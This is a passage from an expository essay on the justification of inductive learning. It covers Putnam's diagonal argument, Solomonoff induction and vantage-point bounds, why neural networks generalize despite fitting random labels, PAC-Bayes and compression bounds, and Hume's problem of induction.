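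The mixture over all computable predictors would have a regret of at most log₂(1/w) against any predictor with weight w in the mixture. If the data come from a computable probability distribution, its forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. However, the mixture is not computable, and by an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, no computable predictor has both guarantees.

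Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next outcome that p gives a probability of at most 1/2. Since p is computable, so is this sequence, and a program that generates it can predict it without loss. But p loses at least 1 bit in every round, so its regret against that program grows without limit.

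For example, let p be the forecaster that starts from a uniform prior and, after h tasty bowls out of n, gives "tasty" a probability of (h+1)/(n+2). Its first forecast is 1/2, so we can make the first bowl tasty. The next forecast is 2/3, so we make the second bowl bad, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. If we continue this way, the bowls alternate between tasty and bad forever. This sequence is easy to predict, but p never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2.

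Belot's way of improving a method would add this pattern to the ones p can learn, but the improved predictor would still be computable, so it would have its own troublesome sequence.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor in 1964, and Leonid Levin later gave it a rigorous form. It uses a universal computer U, which can imitate any other computer given a suitable interpreter. U runs a program whose bits are fair coin tosses, and M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. The predicted probability that a tasty bowl follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

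Coin tosses produce any given string of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M is a mixture that gives more weight to predictors with shorter descriptions. If U needs ℓ(ν) bits to specify a predictor ν, then on every sequence x

$$L(M,x)-L(\nu,x)\;\leq\;\ell(\nu).$$

If 50 bits are enough to make U print the alternating sequence, M gives every initial part of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−50), so its total loss never exceeds 50 bits. M can give the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 50 mornings, because each such morning adds at least 1 bit of loss. The same bound allows 8 million bits of regret against a predictor that takes 8 million bits, about a megabyte, to specify.

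Some programs stop producing output without finishing the sequence. M's forecasts for 1 and 0 can therefore add up to less than 1, which is why Sterkenburg calls M a "semi-predictor". Including these programs makes the construction possible, because a computer can list all programs but no computer can pick out exactly those that never stop producing output.

No algorithm can compute M, but we can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. These estimates never fall. A forecast, however, is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates may rise and fall, and we cannot tell when they are close to the true value.

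Sterkenburg shows that no procedure can approximate the forecasts from below either. If one could, we could build a sequence by adding tasty bowls until the rising estimates put the forecast for another tasty bowl above 1/2, then adding a bad bowl and repeating. Each wait must end because M learns every computable sequence. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give infinitely many of its bowls a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that M learns every such sequence.

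Anyone who wants to use M has to decide at some point that an estimate is good enough. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make it, we cannot carry out the method after all. Adding stronger, uncomputable methods to the pool does not help, because, as Sterkenburg notes, versions of the same argument apply at every further level.

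Another drawback is that M depends on the choice of U. If an interpreter for one universal computer takes 1,000 bits on another, switching from the first to the second raises the total loss by at most 1,000 bits. That increase hardly matters on an endless sequence but can matter more than anything else on a short one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 result that, on sequences of any fixed length, a universal predictor can distribute its probabilities in any way. So there is a universal computer whose M, after a hundred tasty bowls in a row, assigns a probability close to 1 to the next one being bad.

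### Relative to what the learner can access

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by including the learner's circumstances in the definition. They take from Schurz the idea of competing only with accessible methods, and measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only the title. Everything the learner can draw on makes up its "information vantage point". They formalize this as a universal computer U with access to an infinite data tape q, which might hold a snapshot of the World Wide Web.

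Let M^q be the Solomonoff predictor whose programs can read q. A rival μ_p runs on code p, which may be infinitely long and may include random digits. The amount of information that p holds about the data x, beyond what is already in q, is the number of bits that access to p would save:

$$MI^q(p:x)=L(M^q,x)-L(M^{p,q},x).$$

Here M^{p,q} can read both p and q. Their main theorem states that, for every x, p and q,

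$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\leq\;MI^q(p:x)+c,$$

where c depends only on U. The reason is that M^{p,q} can find the rival's code and run it, so its loss is at most the rival's plus a constant. Replacing L(μ_p, x) by L(M^{p,q}, x) therefore changes the left-hand side by no more than c in the rival's favor, and what remains is the definition of MI^q(p:x).

For example, let x be the outcomes of the next 1,000 mornings, and suppose they look random to the learner. A rival whose code lists those outcomes has no loss and beats M^q by about 1,000 bits, but its code also contains about 1,000 bits of information about x. Another rival's code might contain a billion random digits unrelated to x. A bound based on code length would allow a regret of a billion bits, but in this bound the digits add almost nothing. And if a sophisticated forecasting program is already available online, only the short command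 that downloads it counts toward M^q's regret.

A second theorem limits how such information can arise. Suppose that a procedure of r bits, with access to q and any number of coin tosses, writes the rival's code. On average, that code holds at most r bits of information about x beyond what is in q, up to a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. If the people who design predictors are computable processes, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, they cannot reliably invent one that does much better than M^q when they have access to the same q.

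They also derive a more familiar guarantee. If a computable distribution generates the data, the complexity of that distribution given q bounds M^q's expected regret against every rival, computable or not. They consider this the weaker result in practice, because the learner's vantage point doesn't limit how complex the world can be, though it does limit which rivals the learner could have used instead.

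The main theorem holds only for log loss, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. If M^q must predict either 0 or 1 every morning, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which it is always wrong. One of the two constant rules, always predicting 0 or always predicting 1, is right at least half the time on that sequence, although its code contains almost no information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unnatural, since constructing it requires M^q itself, and they speculate that a modified bound might cover other losses.

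M^q's predictions also depend on whether past data are in q or in the sequence it has had to predict. Suppose a million bowls have all been tasty. A Solomonoff predictor that forecast all of them gives the next bowl only a tiny probability of being bad. One that starts afresh, with the same million outcomes on its data tape, gives "bad" a probability that stays above some fixed positive number however long the record is. The second predictor competes only on the new outcomes, so a rival that always predicts "bad" is not penalized for the million earlier bowls.

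### What remains relative

Ebtekar and colleagues claim that algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Solomonoff induction, provides the only known answer to the higher-level no-free-lunch problem, that past problems do not determine what the next one will be like. They claim that no realistic alternative will do substantially better than M^q, but not that M^q will predict accurately.

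Sterkenburg published a much more skeptical assessment of Solomonoff induction in March 2026, before their paper. It does not discuss vantage points, but several of its criticisms still apply. Solomonoff called his predictor a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation to it, because we can design a universal computer that runs that method first and stop the calculation before it reaches any other. The ideal was attractive only because it learns every computable pattern, and no computable approximation does. In his view, all that remains is the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

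He also doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to the guarantee. The guarantee follows from giving every predictor in the pool a positive weight, and the same family of universal predictors results if the program bits come from a suitable source other than fair coin tosses. He therefore suspects that anyone who argues for one universal computer over another is arguing for a particular inductive bias.

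The vantage point partly resolves this. The learner does not choose what it has access to, and if several computers are available, q can contain interpreters for all of them. Ebtekar and colleagues also propose that everyone agree on a simple U for which the constants are small. But they point out that if q is finite, we can build it into the computer, which turns M^q into ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. The learner's information and the agreed U therefore take the place of the choice of machine.

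The constant c also limits what can be concluded from the theorem when data are scarce. In the modulo-19 example, a forecaster that treats all values as equally likely loses only about 68 bits on the sixteen unknown values. If c were 68 or more, this forecaster would satisfy the bound without learning anything.

Whether Ebtekar and colleagues have the only known answer depends on what an answer must show. If it must show that a bias will suit the next problem, M^q does not provide one. If it only has to show that no available rival would have done much better, Schurz's meta-induction already does so for a finite pool, using a method that people can run in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the comparison to rivals nobody has thought of yet.

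M^q is also a model-dependent algorithm, with U and q in place of the hypothesis class. Two learners with different information can disagree about tomorrow's bowl even if both use M^q. By the same reasoning as in the main theorem, the learner who does worse falls behind by at most the number of bits of information the other has about the bowls, plus a constant.

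## Neural networks, where the model is not written down

ERM, Bayesian updating and even Solomonoff induction each take a model that someone can write down, but the model is much harder to write down for a neural network. A network passes each instance through layers of simple units. The connections between units have numbers called weights, which determine the function the network computes. Training usually starts from random weights and uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a few examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on those examples.

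The obvious choice of model is the class of all functions that some setting of the weights computes. One small image classifier from 2016 had 1,649,402 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the class has at most about 2^(53 million) members, so the bound for finite classes applies. With 50,000 training images, it limits the expected excess risk to 19, which theorists call vacuous because no risk exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion images. Yet the network learned from 50,000 images to classify new ones with 86 percent accuracy, so its success depended on assumptions that this class does not capture.

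Perhaps training only ever reaches a small part of the class, simple enough for uniform convergence to hold there.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten categories such as birds and trucks. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one, then trained the same networks with the same settings. The random labels had no connection to the images, so there was nothing to learn. The table shows the results without regularization. On the real labels, all four networks reached a training accuracy of 100 percent.

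| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

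Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the real ones. On ImageNet, a network fit 95.20 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily toward 90 percent, the error of random guessing.

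The random labels define their own learning problem, in which the Inception network's risk exceeded its empirical error by about 0.9. A bound on this gap that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the sample size has the same value for real and random labels, so it must be at least about 0.9 to hold for the random ones. This rules out useful bounds from the VC dimension, even that of the functions training can reach, and from uniform stability, which measures how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced, whatever the labels. Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the images but not on their labels, because it measures how well the class fits random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1.

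*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, draws the same limited conclusion. The experiment shows that an informative bound has to use something more, such as the sizes of the weights, a prior or the geometry of the data, but it does not show that networks cannot generalize.

Explicit regularization also does not fully explain why these networks generalize. Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent when random image cropping and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, were removed. With regularization on, the ImageNet network still fit about 90 percent of the random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

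Noise also limits bounds on the gap between a network's risk and its empirical error, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the Bayes optimal predictor has a risk of 0.2, a network that fits every training label has an empirical error of 0 and a risk of at least 0.2. The gap is then at least 0.2 at every sample size, so no valid bound on it can shrink to zero. The network's risk may still be close to 0.2, the lowest possible. This combination of a perfect fit and good predictions is called benign interpolation.

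### When every reachable classifier is good

A bound could still account for the real labels by considering only the classifiers that training reaches on real data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such a bound can also fail, even if all of those classifiers have tiny risk.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's simplest example, each instance has a few signal features, which determine its label, and N noise features, which are unrelated to it. The learner is a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on each of m examples. Its weights are then the sum of the training instances, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With their choice of scale, the signal in a new instance adds 4 to the score for the correct label, while the noise adds or subtracts a random amount of about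 32√(m/N). If N is 1,000 times m, the noise term is typically about 1, and the classifier mislabels about 4 new instances in 100,000.

On a training example, the noise also matches its own contribution to the weights, which adds about 32 more to the correct side. If we reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training sample, the signal still adds 4 but the noise subtracts about 32, so the classifier mislabels every example in the reversed sample.

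The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed sample is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence requires every reachable classifier to have an empirical error close to its risk on all but a small share of samples. But whichever small share we exclude, some sample and its reversal both remain. The classifier trained on the first has a risk near 0 but an empirical error of 1 on the second. Even the tightest uniform convergence bound is therefore close to 1.

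Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a neural network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the moved points. They conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many microscopic fluctuations around the training data.

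They also measured how some existing bounds change with sample size. For a network trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7, while bounds based on the sizes of the weights grew by a factor of almost 5. Larger batches gave better results.

The proof covers particular constructions, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularization. The proof is also consistent with the fundamental theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

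### Where the bias comes from

Part of a network's bias lies in its architecture, the way its units are connected. In the table, Inception and the network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of weights, and both fit real and random labels perfectly. But when trained on real labels, Inception reaches 86 percent test accuracy and the other network reaches 52 percent. Inception applies the same small filters all over an image, which suits objects that can appear anywhere in it.

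The training procedure also affects which solution is learned, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with linear models. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along the direction of the training input, (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm. Theorists call this preference an implicit bias because it is not written into the loss function.

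The preference depends on how we describe the instances. If we measure the second feature in units half as large, its value doubles, and gradient descent ends at about (0.29, 1.18). For a new instance with features (1, 0), the prediction changes from 1 to 0.29, although the data contain the same information.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the bias of SGD helps networks generalize but is not necessary. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data well. These networks generalized competitively with networks trained by SGD. His explanation is that, among the weight settings that fit real data, those that generalize well vastly outnumber those that do not.

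The data also matter, since the same architecture and training procedure produced a good classifier from real labels and a useless one from random labels. When a pretrained network is trained further, its starting weights already depend on earlier data.

It is hard to describe a neural network as a general rule that takes a model as input, because its user chooses an architecture and a training procedure without knowing exactly which preferences they produce together. The user of a support vector machine, by contrast, can name the class that a kernel determines. No known guarantee covers every choice of architecture and training procedure in the way that ERM's guarantee covers every small class.

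### Bounds that depend on a preference

Wilson holds that understanding these results "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". A learner can use a very flexible class if it prefers some members to others, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias. His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each degree. It fits structured data reasonably well using mostly low-degree terms, but can also fit pure noise.

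The Occam's Razor bound depends on the prior probability of the chosen function, not on the size of the function class. If the prior roughly halves with each additional bit of description, we can compute the bound by training the network, measuring its training error, compressing the network and using the compressed file size as the description length.

With 50,000 images, a network description of 4,000 bits (500 bytes) and no training errors, the bound is about 17 percent. For random labels the bound exceeds 1, so it is vacuous. Most ways of assigning ten categories to 50,000 images take about 166,000 bits to describe, and a network that reproduces them cannot have a much shorter description. The bound can therefore distinguish these two cases, which the VC dimension cannot.

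PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to learners that choose among many networks. Suppose a learner draws random weights until the network fits all 50,000 images, and one random network in 10¹⁰⁰ does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior is then ln 10¹⁰⁰, or about 230. With a suitable η, the bound on the expected risk is about 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. This calculation applies to random drawing, not to SGD, and the fraction of random networks that fit the data is hard to estimate when the networks are large.

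Researchers have obtained informative bounds for real networks too. Wilson reports a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that a network with millions of weights has a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Later work extended such bounds to language models with billions of weights. Some of these bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can be easier to compress.

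Recent bounds for language models are still loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where a token is a word or part of a word. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and the measured loss was 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.37 bits to guessing among about 165. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, uniform guessing gives 17.97, and the measured loss was 6.43. With a smaller calibration set, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

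Other work applies these methods to new kinds of learning. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the choice of instructions for a language model and notes that priors that capture structure in the data can tighten the bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training that rewards a model for answers that can be checked.

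Many of the bounds apply to a modified network rather than the one people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for the language model LLaMA2 applies to a version with weights rounded to 2 bits, and may not hold for the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but that bound cannot be extended to the original classifier. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the ability to compress a network is itself informative.

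### Why the preference suits the data

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that some of these bounds are informative but deny that the bounds complete the explanation. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, and they know of no theorem linking this to generalization comparable to the classical results for the simplicity of a class. They also point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, as the minimum norm depended on the units above.

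The Occam's Razor bound applies to individual functions, but it is tighter for functions with higher prior probability, so shortness helps only if the prior favors short functions. For a compressible network that fits the data, the bound assumes only that the data are i.i.d. But it does not explain why such a network exists for this problem or why training finds it. So Wilson is right that existing theory can certify some trained networks, but their success still needs an explanation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues argue.

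Goldblum and colleagues propose that neural networks and real-world data both tend toward low complexity. They report that larger language models generate sequences of lower complexity, and that even networks designed for images have a bias that suits tabular data. If this is right, it explains why one architecture works in many fields.

Researchers disagree about how far the match extends. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Teney and others, which found that a standard type of network is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss a narrower explanation by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who attribute success on images to specific statistical regularities in image datasets. A third possibility is that the way people collect and organize data makes simple patterns easier to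 find.

Ebtekar and colleagues ask what "low complexity" is relative to, and object that an argument from past success only moves the problem of induction up a level. In their view, specialized assumptions cannot explain systems that people use on increasingly arbitrary tasks, so the explanation must be a universal bias, close to Solomonoff induction relative to the information the system has. The ability to approximate any function is not a sufficient explanation, because histograms have it too.

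They offer several pieces of evidence. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that functions computable by narrow networks take up disproportionately large regions of the weight space of wide ones, so random weights are more likely to produce these functions. Under some assumptions, Arthur Jacot linked a certain norm of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction.

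Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge gaps in each case. Nobody has shown that the preference for narrow networks extends to all short programs, or that practical training minimizes Jacot's norm. The experiment with random programs does not explain why the networks succeeded on new inputs. By the no-free-lunch theorems, the training data are compatible with any behavior on those inputs, so the networks must already have had a suitable bias.

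A general-purpose system also need not have a universal bias. It can do well on most tasks people give it if those tasks share enough structure, even if its bias would fail on many other computable patterns. Teney's findings about tables suggest that at least some networks have a narrower bias.

### What a held-out test can replace

Practitioners can usually find out how well a trained network performs without any of these bounds, by testing it on images that played no part in its training. Since the network is fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as to any single hypothesis, however many weights it has. With 10,000 test images, the test error is within 1.4 percentage points of the risk with 95 percent confidence. Inception's test error of 14.25 percent would indicate a risk between about 12.9 and 15.6 percent, provided nobody had used those images to make choices about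 the network.

The test replaces uniform convergence as a way to estimate the risk of one trained network on one distribution. Users cannot use it to predict whether an architecture will work or how many examples it needs, so it does not replace a guarantee made before training. Its estimate also does not cover images from a different source.

A test also doesn't explain why training found a good classifier. Inception's test accuracy was 86 percent after training on real labels and 10 percent after training on random ones. These accuracies show which network is useful, but both networks had the same architecture and fit their training labels perfectly, so the explanation has to involve how the functions the network tends to learn match the real labels. The bound of 16.6 percent measures risk less precisely than a test, but it shows that a short description and a low training error are together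 enough to ensure good predictions.

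## What a model-relative guarantee justifies

Held-out tests and learning guarantees both depend on assumptions about where the data come from, and the guarantees also depend on a model. Whether users can justify these assumptions is a version of the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century.

### Hume's fork

Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He thought every such inference relies on the principle that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same" (*Treatise*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*). He rejected two ways of arguing for this principle. A deductive argument fails because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. An argument from experience would infer that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far,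 but that inference relies on the same principle. Philosophers call this dilemma Hume's fork, with a deductive horn and an empirical one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the no-free-lunch theorems only to the deductive horn. Every data-only algorithm does badly in some possible situation, so we cannot show by logic alone that it does well. This is stronger than the observation that any induction can go wrong, because logic does not even guarantee that the algorithm will probably succeed.

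But counting possible situations cannot prove the empirical horn. Someone who accepts every no-free-lunch theorem can still hold that experience gives good reason to trust a particular algorithm, and the only objection to that is Hume's charge of circularity. Skepticism about induction depends on both horns, so the theorems alone do not establish it.

### One assumption or many

Hume's charge concerns a single principle, the uniformity of nature, which he thought every induction assumes. Elliott Sober objected that Hume had shifted the quantifiers. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not mean that one woman is everyone's mother. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse relies on the laws of motion, while someone new to papayas who predicts how one will taste relies on a link between color,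 softness and taste, and neither assumption would help with the other prediction.

Samir Okasha and John Norton conclude that induction is local. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, holds that no rule of induction applies everywhere and that facts about the subject warrant each inference. This would answer John Stuart Mill's question of why a single case is sometimes enough for a generalization while thousands are sometimes too few. In the chemist's case, one sample of a salt was enough because of a fact about crystals. No such fact supported the generalization that every animal moves its lower jaw, and the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus believed the crocodile was an exception. Norton argues that the problem of induction is about justifying universal rules, so it cannot be set up if there are none.

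Norton's position conflicts with that of Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who keep general rules such as ERM and put the local assumptions into the model. The practical difference may be small, because ERM's guarantee is a theorem with conditions, and Norton could say that facts about a particular market, such as a steady supply from the same orchards, warrant using ERM there. The philosopher Marc Lange raises a more serious challenge to the local view by describing episodes in the history of science where investigators generalized with hardly any background theory.

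### Where the regress leads

As Sober emphasized, local assumptions also need support. Relying on them therefore replaces Hume's circle with a regress. Suppose the newcomer considers only rectangles in the color-softness plane because related fruits on the mainland taste best when they are neither too hard nor too soft. People learned that from earlier tastings, but generalizing from those tastings required an assumption about mainland orchards, which came from even earlier observations.

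Okasha finds the regress "somehow less problematic". In Hume's version, all induction seems to rest on one general assumption that nobody can test, whereas a belief about mainland orchards is specific enough to investigate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that this is much closer to how people inquire, but do not think it settles the matter.

Learning from experience which models tend to work does not end the regress, because learning a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem, and the no-free-lunch count by Ebtekar and colleagues applies to it too. Suppose a traveler visits a hundred islands, each with the same eight kinds of papaya, and learns how every kind tastes before leaving each island. An island can have any of 2⁸ = 256 labelings. After 98 islands, 65,536 possibilities remain for the last two, and each of the 256 labelings of the next island occurs in exactly 256 of them,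 even if all 98 islands had the same labeling. In general, with n instances per problem, k labels and m of N problems solved, k^((N−m)n) histories remain, and k^((N−m−1)n) of them contain any given answer to the next problem.

This result also belongs to the deductive horn. If the traveler replies that the islands have always agreed so far, that reply is an induction from those islands to others, and it assumes that islands are alike.

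Norton thinks the regress is harmless. His example is our confidence that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, which rests on the conservation of energy. In a lecture of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz reviewed the support for that law, from falling weights and springs to heat engines, chemical reactions and batteries. In each case, a capacity for work that disappeared in one form reappeared in another. Those results rest in turn on experiments such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Each time we ask what supports a result, we find further results from ordinary science. Relativity and quantum theory later added their own support for the law.

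Norton argues that this chain need not lead to ever more general principles, because results in different sciences support one another in all directions. Scientists can also adopt an assumption provisionally and find the evidence for it later. Some of the support is circular, but he holds that a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the result undetermined.

The example shows convincingly that a scientist can support any one assumption by drawing on others. It is a less convincing answer to someone who doubts all of them at once, because all the support Norton cites is itself inductive. Norton sets aside the complaint that inductions sometimes fail, since that is part of what makes them inductions. But Hume asked why we should expect them to succeed even most of the time, and past results would support each other in the same way even if nature's regularities ended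 tomorrow.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude, more modestly, that if we trace the reasons for choosing a hypothesis class, we soon reach beliefs that nobody got from a learning algorithm, such as what people know about fruit. Justifying those beliefs is the old problem of induction, which they argue the no-free-lunch theorems neither deepen nor solve.

### Starting from what is not in doubt

How serious the regress is depends on what a justification is supposed to achieve. On a foundational view, a belief is justified only if everything that supports it is justified too. If the chain of reasons never reaches a foundation, nothing in it is justified, and a guarantee relative to a model only moves the question of justification from the algorithm to the model.

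In *What a Theory of Induction Could Be*, Strasser (2026) grants that induction requires an unjustified assumption of uniformity, but wants to state it precisely and prove that reasonable inferences follow from it. The main obstacle is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Call an emerald grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue, so the assumption that the future will resemble the past supports predicting both that emeralds first examined later will be green and that they will be blue. An assumption that favors green over grue seems too specific to be a foundation for induction.

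Strasser's candidate is roughly that the same laws of chance govern the universe at all times. He models basic observations as sensor readings, which can be physically the same or different at two times, so that the assumption does not have to name particular properties. In his view, this foundation would underlie the inductive methods that humans have inherited through evolution, but he does not expect it to guide scientists. So even if Strasser is right, the newcomer still has to choose a hypothesis class on other grounds.

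Other philosophers have given up the search for foundations. Sterkenburg cites Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that writing down a question about a belief is not enough to create real doubt. Isaac Levi rejected "pedigree epistemology", which obliges people to justify the beliefs they already have, and Bas van Fraassen rejected what he called "defensive epistemology". On their view, inquiry always starts from beliefs the inquirer does not doubt, and the interesting question is how to improve them. Otto Neurath compared this to a crew that has to rebuild its ship at sea.

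Relative guarantees suit this project well. Someone who believes that one of a thousand rules accurately predicts how papayas taste, but doesn't know which, can taste 5,000 papayas and use ERM to find a rule that is probably almost as good as the best. Pedro Domingos calls induction a "knowledge lever" because it turns a little knowledge into much more. The reason to prefer ERM to anti-ERM does not depend on how the person came to believe that one of the rules is accurate.

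Astrologers also start from beliefs they do not doubt. If their class contains a thousand rules that predict a papaya's taste from the positions of the planets, ERM has the same guarantee for them as for anyone else. This is less permissive than it may seem, because uniform convergence also lets them find out how poor their rules are. If half of all papayas are tasty and the best rule mislabels almost half of the sample, the astrologers have a reason for the real doubt that Peirce thought should start an inquiry, though they have to find a better class themselves.

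Sterkenburg concedes that this picture is neater than practice. People who train neural networks often arrive at an architecture by trial and error, without understanding its biases, and they trust the result because it does well on a test. He replies that practitioners still have to narrow the options somehow, and that it is better to use biases that fit what they believe about the subject.

In a 2000 book on Hume's problem, Colin Howson compared induction with deductive logic. Logic does not supply the premises of an argument, and a deduction can be valid even if its premises are false. Howson accepted Hume's argument but held that inductive reasoning can be sound in a similar sense, when its conclusions are consistent with its premises. In his account, the premises include prior probabilities, and the laws of probability serve as the logic.

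Like the conclusion of a valid argument, a learning guarantee follows from its assumptions, which are that the data are i.i.d. and the hypothesis class is fixed in advance. But a guarantee requires more than consistency, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all labelings is consistent and still never learns anything about unseen instances.

### Choosing means for an end

Formal learning theory, the source of the means-ends argument for simple classes, starts from this relativity. It grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte, Konstantin Genin and others have developed it. They fix a question, the possible observations and a goal, and then ask which methods reach the goal.

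The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) begins with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold method conjectures that they are as soon as the first raven is black, and drops the conjecture only if a raven of another color appears. A skeptical method never goes beyond the observations. If some observed raven is not black, both methods end up with the right answer. If all ravens are black, the bold method is right from the first raven on, while the skeptical one never answers the question. So anyone whose goal is to settle on the right answer, whatever it is, should generalize. This argument does not assume that nature is uniform, and it holds even though the next raven could be white.

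The same reasoning applies to Goodman's emeralds. Suppose either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some unknown date. A learner who conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears, and then switches to the matching version of grue, always reaches the truth with at most one change of mind. A learner who keeps conjecturing that the color is about to change never reaches the truth if all emeralds are green. The argument treats the hypotheses alike and does not depend on whether we describe emeralds as green or as grue.

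Which method is best depends on which sequences are possible. Schulte and others have described versions of Goodman's riddle of induction in which the best method, after seeing only green emeralds, predicts that they are grue. The assumptions about which sequences are possible are therefore a model, and the conclusion about method is relative to it.

These guarantees also differ from those of statistical learning theory in what they ensure. The bold ornithologist will eventually be right and stay right, but can never be sure that this has happened. A PAC guarantee gives a sample size, but it does not ensure that the learner finds the truth, which may lie outside H.

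### Before and after the sample

*Reliable Reasoning* (2007), by the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni, introduced many philosophers to PAC learning. Harman and Kulkarni defend the book in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009). They propose to judge an inductive method by its reliability, meaning the probability that its conclusions are correct, and the theorems of Vapnik and Chervonenkis are a way to assess this. They object to the popular view that people justify their methods of inference by adjusting methods and beliefs to each other until everything fits, which is called reflective equilibrium. Such equilibria, they say, are fragile and unreliable.

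Some philosophers appeal to reliability, and Norton objects that a process that has been reliable so far may not remain so. This is a good objection to an argument from past success. But Harman and Kulkarni derive reliability from mathematical assumptions, so the question for them is whether those assumptions hold.

Another difficulty is that reliability is a property of the method, not of each conclusion it reaches. Suppose that half of all papayas are green and that either all papayas are tasty or only the orange ones are. A learner tastes seven papayas picked at random. If any is bad, it concludes that only orange papayas are tasty, and otherwise it concludes that all are. The learner is wrong only if green papayas are bad and all seven it tasted were orange. The chance of picking seven orange papayas is 1 in 128, so the method finds the true rule with a probability of more than 99 percent.

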